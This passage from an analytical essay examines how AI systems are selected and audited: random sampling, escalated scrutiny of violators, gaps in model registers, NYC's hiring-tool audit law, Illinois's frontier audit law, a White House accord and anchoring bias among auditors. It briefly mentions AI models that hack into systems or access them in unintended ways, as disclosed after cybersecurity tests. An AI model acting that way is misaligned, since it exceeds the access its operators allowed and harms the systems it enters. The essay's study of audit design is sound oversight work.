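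With one fault in three draws, the 95 percent confidence interval for the number of faulty unflagged models is very wide, from 1 to 83. A single round can only give an estimate of 0, 31, 62 or 93. After 20 rounds with the same fault rate, the reviewers would have 60 draws, and the interval would narrow to roughly 20 to 42. That would show that most of the faulty models had no flag, which reviews of flagged models could not show.

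Reviewers could cover the models faster by leaving out those they had already drawn. They would then cover 60 of the 93 in 20 rounds and all of them in 31. But a developer whose model had just been drawn would know that it would not be drawn again until the cycle ended, and could update it in the meantime. Keeping every model in the draw prevents this, but coverage is slower.

### Inspecting violators until they comply

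The seven flagged models in the example stay on the list indefinitely. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington analysed a scheme in which a regulator inspects violators more often, but only until they comply. The extra inspections are partly a punishment, and the prospect of escaping them gives violators a reason to comply. A regulator with limited fines can therefore get more compliance from the same number of inspections.

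The effect depends on how much it costs to comply. Suppose a developer pays $200,000 each time a review finds a violation, and a flagged model leaves the list after three rounds of compliance. We can compare the seven-and-three split with drawing all ten reviews by lot, which gives every model a 10 percent chance:

| Cost of complying, per round | All ten reviews by lot | Seven on flagged models, three by lot |
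|---|---|---|
| Under about $6,500 | Always complies | Always complies |
| $6,500–$20,000 | Always complies | Complies only while flagged |
| $20,000–$2.2 million | Never complies | Complies only while flagged |
| Over about $2.2 million | Never complies | Never complies |

Targeting flagged models helps when complying is expensive, because a developer that would otherwise risk a violation complies for a while. It may even spend more than $200,000 a round on complying, because three rounds of compliance take its model off the list, and the next review is then 31 rounds away on average. But targeting makes things worse in the second row, where a 10 percent chance of review was enough to make developers comply and a 3.2 percent chance is too low. The reviews drawn by lot therefore discourage violations as well as producing an estimate, and cutting them would weaken both the deterrent and the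 estimate.

The best evidence on such a scheme comes from American air pollution law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can label a plant a high priority violator, which brings more inspections and larger fines until the plant resolves every outstanding violation. One Texas refinery received the label in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. A minor release the next year brought double the usual fine. The refinery lost the label after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and by 2013 scrutiny was back to normal.

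Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used 2.3 million quarterly records from 2007 to 2013 to estimate what investment, fines and the label cost industrial plants, and then simulated a system that ignored a plant's history. In that system, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep damage the same.

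These effects are large, but they come from a model of how plants respond, and nobody has tried the alternative in practice. They also cover inspections, fines and the label together, so they don't show what extra inspections would achieve alone. Blundell and colleagues explain that even plants in compliance could expect regular inspections, so the EPA's system differs from one that leaves plants with clean records unchecked.

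The result gives reviewers a good reason to return to a flagged AI model if somebody can penalise the developer and a verified repair takes the model off the list. Most outside reviewers can publish what they find but can't impose a fine. Without some consequence, extra reviews mainly show whether the fault is still there.

### No complete list of AI systems

The IRS can draw returns by lot because taxpayers send them in, but this leaves out people who don't file. By Johnson's figures, they accounted for $63 billion of the $696 billion tax gap in 2022. No complete list of AI models exists, but the calculation above assumed that somebody knew about all 100.

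The nearest thing to a list is Hugging Face's catalogue of models with public weights. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, it holds more than 2 million. The study examined 1.88 million of them:

| Models on Hugging Face, to August 2025 | Number | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| All those examined | 1,880,000 | 100% |
| With at least 200 downloads | 851,000 | 97.6% |
| In the 200 most downloaded in at least one week | 2,875 | 49.6% |

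A lottery that gives every model an equal chance would waste most of the reviews on models that few people download. In a random sample of 300, more than half would have fewer than 200 downloads each, and probably none would be among the 2,875 models that account for half of all downloads. The size of the list is a lesser obstacle, because a sample of 300 gives a margin of error of at most about six percentage points for the share of models with a fault, whether the list has 100,000 entries or 2 million.

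Reviewers could instead draw downloads at random and examine the model each one came from. About 150 of the 300 draws would go to the 2,875 popular models, and the rest to less popular ones. The share of draws that turn up a faulty model would estimate the share of downloads that go to faulty models, which is closer to what matters to users. To estimate the number of faulty models, reviewers would divide each finding by the model's chance of selection, as before.

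However, downloads are a rough guide to use. Some software automatically downloads an old model whenever programmers test their code, even though nobody uses the model. Many entries are also compressed or adapted copies of other models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4 percent. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6 percent. A list organised by uploader would count the same underlying model several times and often attribute it to the wrong organisation.

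Hugging Face also doesn't list closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, or the hiring tools and customer-service agents that companies build on them. A list of models can't replace a list of systems, because the same model can be safe in one product and harmful in another.

To be useful, a sampling frame would need an entry for each version of each system that people can use. Each entry should list the developer, the underlying model, the release and withdrawal dates, the rough number of users and the kind of access available to reviewers. Knowing the number of users and the kind of access would let reviewers choose sensible selection probabilities and work out in advance what they could test.

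Systems whose developers refuse access should stay in the sample. Suppose reviewers draw 300 systems, gain access to 240 and find faults in 24. The fault rate among the systems they examined is 10 percent, but the rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 8 percent, if none of the other 60 are faulty, to 28 percent, if all of them are. Replacing those 60 with systems from more cooperative developers would hide this uncertainty without reducing it.

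Reviewers can also estimate how much a list is missing by comparing it with another. If one list has 400 systems, a second has 300, and 120 appear on both, then the first list contains 40 percent of the systems on the second. If it also contains 40 percent of all systems, there are about 1,000 in total, and 420 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because well-known systems tend to appear on every list and obscure ones on none. Developers know what they have released, so requiring them to register it would fill many of these gaps.

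## Audits required by law, and auditors assigned by a third party

If a register showed which systems exist, a law could require an audit of each one. Someone would still have to decide which systems the law covers, what triggers an audit, who conducts it, and what the auditor examines. A past finding can still influence some of these decisions even if it no longer influences others.

One of the ten models from the beginning has a flag. Under a law that requires a yearly audit of every model, all ten get the same number of audits. Suppose each audit takes 400 hours, and auditors normally spend 100 on each of four areas. The auditor of the flagged model might instead spend 300 hours on cybersecurity, where the earlier fault was, and about 33 on each of the other three areas. The flag no longer brings the model more audits, but those three areas each get a third of the time they get in the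 nine models without a flag.

The four decisions work differently under three current schemes. Local Law 144 is a New York City law on hiring software, SB 315 is an Illinois law on the most advanced AI models, and the White House accord is a voluntary agreement with six companies.

| | Which systems | What triggers a review | Who conducts it | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Hiring tools that employers judge to be covered | A yearly deadline for the audit, but mostly complaints for the city's checks | An auditor the employer hires | Selection rates by race and sex |
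| SB 315 | Frontier models from developers with over $500 million in revenue | A yearly deadline from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | The developer's compliance with its safety duties |
| White House accord | Models from the six companies that signed | The companies' own promise | An auditor the company hires | Whether internal controls work |

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.70. By a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible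 discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

The yearly deadline applies to the employer's audit. The city checks whether an employer has done one mostly in response to complaints, because the law gives the responsible agency no power to investigate proactively, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). For that study, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

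The other 373 employers may or may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so two employers can use the same software and only one may have to audit it. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that is breaking the law from one that has no covered tool. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count the audits but can't calculate what share of the required audits they represent.

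A later and wider search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had a similar result. They collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

Employers also had reason to withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the students' collection were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* also mentions an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost more than the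 maximum fine of $547,500 a year for not publishing. Withheld findings can't draw further reviews. If anything, a complaint system would direct the city's attention to the employers that had disclosed the most.

In practice, complaints gave New York City little direction on where to enforce Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city received two complaints in that time. The Comptroller's staff also made 12 test calls, and the city routed three of them correctly. These figures matter for which systems get reviewed, because a complaint that never reaches the right office can't trigger a review.

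The low number of complaints was probably due less to misrouting than to applicants not knowing they had anything to complain about. Even if three quarters of all complaints were misrouted, the two that arrived would imply that applicants made only about eight in two years. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which reprints the Comptroller's newsletter, reports that applicants are often unaware when AI tools screen them.

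The city also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. Thirty-two is a small number of companies for a city of New York's size, but the gap between one and 17 shows that the checks were also not thorough. At the city's rate, checking another 32 companies would have found about one more problem, while reviewing the first 32 more carefully found at least 16 more. Better targeting would have achieved little with checks this weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and that the city agreed to most of the recommendations.

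The employers' own audits have gaps too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let an auditor omit any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because ratios for small groups are unreliable. Employers omitted a fifth of all impact ratios for this reason, and most of those ratios concerned Indigenous groups. But because the cutoff is a percentage, an employer with 200,000 applicants could leave out a group of 3,000, which is large enough for a reliable ratio. Yearly audits under this rule could omit the same groups each time.

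### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days to comply. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI but don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

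According to Cooley (2026), the audit requirement applies only to developers that have both a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and annual gross revenue of more than $500 million. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. A model with 500 billion parameters would therefore pass the computing threshold after about 33 trillion tokens.

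A startup that trains such a model but earns only $100 million a year needs no audit. Companies of any size are also exempt if they train only smaller models, or if they build a product such as a hiring tool or a medical assistant on another company's model. Neither condition depends on past findings, so large developers need an audit every year and small ones are exempt, regardless of their records.

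This means the flag no longer affects the first two decisions, but the results could still look like cumulative advantage. Suppose six of 30 developers meet both conditions, and nobody audits the other 24. After five years the six will have had 30 audits, 24 of them repeats. Coverage is 20 percent, the repeat-audit share is 80 percent and the Gini coefficient is 0.80. The law's size thresholds alone would produce these figures, whatever earlier audits had found.

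Size is a defensible criterion if the main concern is catastrophe, since the largest developers probably have the most dangerous models. The law's reporting duties also concentrate on catastrophic risks, and according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing them. A compliance audit will therefore partly measure a company against its own promises, and a demanding framework gives it more ways to fail than a vague one. Because the focus is on catastrophic risks, a model that misclassifies darker-skinned women could pass the audit without anyone testing for that problem.

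The developer also picks the auditor. The law requires the developer to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by DLA Piper (2026). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But an auditor with no financial interest in the developer may still want to be hired again the next year, and a developer that receives a harsh report can look for a more lenient auditor for its next required audit.

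To see how much this could matter, suppose two firms do all the audits. When a model has ten faults, the strict firm finds eight and the lenient one finds three. Each year 30 percent of the strict firm's clients move to the lenient firm, and 10 percent of the lenient firm's clients move the other way. The lenient firm's share settles where the two flows are equal:

0.10 × lenient firm's share = 0.30 × strict firm's share.

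That gives the lenient firm 75 percent of the audits. Starting from an even split, it would have about 70 percent after three years. Every developer still gets its yearly audit, but the average audit now finds 4.25 faults instead of 5.5. Past findings still affect later audits through the choice of auditor, and the firms that report the fewest faults gain the most work.

Nobody knows the real switching rates, since the audits haven't started, but the concern has some basis in other fields. *Null Compliance* cites pollution research that found fabricated data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors.

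### The White House accord

Companies also choose their own auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company promises to have four layers of oversight, which are internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

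The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal obligation. Its text leaves open whether the steps will become law "over time", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

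The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that no date had been set for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the committee met, so some of the first reviews will probably rely on the companies' own accounts.

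The accord could still widen coverage if the companies keep their promise. Four of the six (Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) have no report on METR's list of evaluations, which is mostly about OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord also shows that problems flagged at a few companies can spread reviews to others instead of concentrating them on those few. It asks every signatory to ensure that its models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways, so the auditors of all six have this to check. Mascellino connects this wording to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed after cybersecurity tests.

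Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the examples of a firm that assesses a company's controls after helping design them, and one that agrees to a scope so narrow that it leaves out major risks. Both could satisfy the accord. Schellman sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but Desai seems right about the gap.

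### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The day before the accord, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed taking the choice of auditor away from developers. Their Federation of American Scientists memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), calls for a neutral federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms and assign them to audits. The government would oversee the firms directly, and AI companies would help fund the system through opt-in fees. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

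The memo overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. METR tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, and most of the academic audits since 2012 didn't need a company's invitation. The memo's claim is more accurate for closed models before release.

The memo points out that accredited auditors examine the accounts of public companies under an independent board. This is a precedent for the accreditation and oversight the memo proposes, but not for neutral assignment, because those companies still choose their auditors.

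In the example with two firms, drawing the auditor by lot would keep the split at 50–50 and the average at 5.5 faults per audit. It would also help reveal which firm was lenient. If developers choose their auditors, a firm that reports few faults may simply have careful clients. A lottery would give both firms similar clients on average, so a lasting difference in their findings must come from the firms. With six developers a year, each firm would do only about three audits, so it would take a long time to detect such a difference. The clearinghouse could speed this up by occasionally assigning both firms to the same model.

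Assigning auditors neutrally doesn't determine which systems get audited. If the clearinghouse served only companies that agreed to pay its fees, developers with the most to hide could stay out, and coverage would depend on which companies volunteered, as it largely does now for frontier models.

Requiring more audits could burden smaller firms, which Desai warns may be unable to afford assurance. An audit that costs $1 million would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a developer just above the Illinois threshold, but 10 percent for a company that earns $10 million. Illinois exempts small developers, which spares them the cost but leaves them unaudited. A shared fund could charge every developer 0.2 percent of revenue, so the smaller company would pay $20,000. Larger developers would then pay more than their own audits cost, and they might refuse if the fees were optional.

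Expertise is harder to distribute. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to assess controls and evidence. Neither skill alone is enough for an audit. A lottery could assign auditors who lack the right skills, or replace a team that had spent a year learning a developer's systems. The clearinghouse could reduce both problems by accrediting firms for particular kinds of work, drawing only from those qualified, and keeping each assignment for, say, three years. This helps only if there are several qualified firms.

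The total number of experts may be a tighter limit. Brundage and colleagues put the full-time workforce in frontier safety evaluation at a few hundred. Suppose it is 300. If an audit takes ten people three months, auditing six developers would use 15 person-years, or 5 percent of the workforce's annual capacity. If a thorough audit takes 20 people a whole year, auditing the same six would use 40 percent, and required audits of large developers could pull reviewers away from other developers. The Illinois requirement may increase concentration even without anyone responding to a flag, unless the demand for audits brings new people into the field.

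Neutral assignment is meant to prevent capture, but the clearinghouse could itself come under pressure. Companies that pay optional fees can threaten to stop after a harsh report, and Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves expect more partisan influence on federal agencies. Publishing the assignment rule and drawing auditors by lot would leave officials with less discretion to abuse. Requiring companies to commit their fees for several years would weaken the threat to stop paying. The accreditation standards would still need protection, because a standard that only industry-friendly firms can meet would bias the pool from which auditors are drawn.

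### Auditors who know the record

Even if a law covers every system and a lottery picks the auditor, the auditor will usually know what earlier reviewers found. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested how such knowledge affects reviewers of scientific papers. They recruited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five top American universities, and offered them a chance to become reviewers for a major machine-learning conference. Each reviewed one of 19 papers that no conference or journal had yet accepted. A random half of the reviewers saw a line in the first-page checklist stating that another leading conference had rejected the paper. The rest saw the same papers without that line.

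The analysis covered 133 reviews. Reviewers who knew of a rejection scored the paper 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who did not, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.30. On five-point scales, the difference was largest for quality (0.46) and clarity (0.44) and smallest for originality (0.21, not statistically significant). Both groups were about equally confident in their scores.

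Stelmakh and colleagues describe the effect as small, but it could matter near a cutoff. At an earlier conference they cite, papers averaging 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33, a difference of one point from one of three reviewers. Some of the gap in acceptance rates must reflect real differences in quality, which the scores only partly capture.

The lower scores may not have been a mistake, since a reviewer who is unsure about a paper could reasonably treat an earlier rejection as evidence that it has problems. But anyone who later combines the two verdicts as if they were independent will give the first one too much weight. Suppose a first auditor gives a model 4 out of 10, and a second would have given it 6 without knowing the first score. If the second auditor puts 40 percent weight on the earlier score, the result is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2.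 A regulator who averages the two reports then gets 4.6 instead of 5. The first auditor's opinion has 70 percent of the weight in that average, although the regulator thinks it has half.

A similar effect in AI audits would let a model's record influence what auditors find, even when it no longer influences how often they audit the model. Suppose two equally faulty models get the same number of audits, but the auditors know that the first has been flagged and record 12 faults in it for every 10 in the second. The first model looks 20 percent worse, and the gap doesn't grow as long as the audit schedule ignores the record. But if a regulator uses those counts to decide which model gets an extra audit, the feedback loop starts again.

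The extra faults could be real, because an auditor who expects problems may search harder. Alternatively, the auditor may be judging borderline answers more harshly. Someone who doesn't know which model produced the answers could grade them again to find out. If this grader confirms the extra faults, the remedy is to search the second model as hard as the first. Otherwise, it is to clarify the grading criteria.

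The experiment may not transfer to audits, for several reasons. The students who took part were novice reviewers, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn against generalising to senior ones. A paper's score is largely a matter of judgement, while many AI tests count failures by a fixed criterion, such as whether a model entered a system it had no permission to enter. Expectations have less room to affect these counts, though auditors still choose what to test and when to stop. The students also learned only that a conference had rejected the paper, which is weak evidence because reviewers often disagree. An audit record can contain a reproducible fault and the developer's repair, and the repair might even make an auditor more lenient towards the model.

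Withholding a detailed audit record also means the next auditor has to spend longer finding the fault. Suppose a fault lies in one of 20 areas, each of which takes 20 hours to test. An auditor who has read the earlier report can check the repair in 20 hours, while one who hasn't would need to test 10.5 areas on average, which takes 210 hours. An auditor who doesn't know the original circumstances might never find very rare faults, such as those that appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's simulations. The record is also difficult to hide when the fault has been in the news. An auditor who interviews a company's staff will know which company it is, whereas Chatbot Arena can conceal a model's name from a voter who reads one answer.

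Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that conferences could hide a paper's history until reviewers have formed their own opinion. Auditors could do something similar. One team would run a standard set of tests on every model, and people who didn't know which model had produced the answers would grade them. The auditors would open the record and retest known faults only after this grading. If this first stage took 100 of the 400 hours, 300 would remain for work that uses the record.

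The first set of grades should stay on file unchanged. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment in which faculty at American medical schools scored proposals and then saw randomly generated scores presented as those of other reviewers. About 47 percent changed their own score, nearly always towards the invented one. Auditors who could revise their first grades after reading the record might do the same.

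Researchers could test whether AI auditors have this bias without waiting for a new law. They could show the same borderline answers to two groups of professional auditors and tell only one group that the model had failed an earlier audit. If the uninformed group marked 20 percent of the answers as failures and the informed group marked 25 percent, about 1,100 grades per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The study would need more grades if each auditor graded many answers, because grades from the same auditor tend to be similar.
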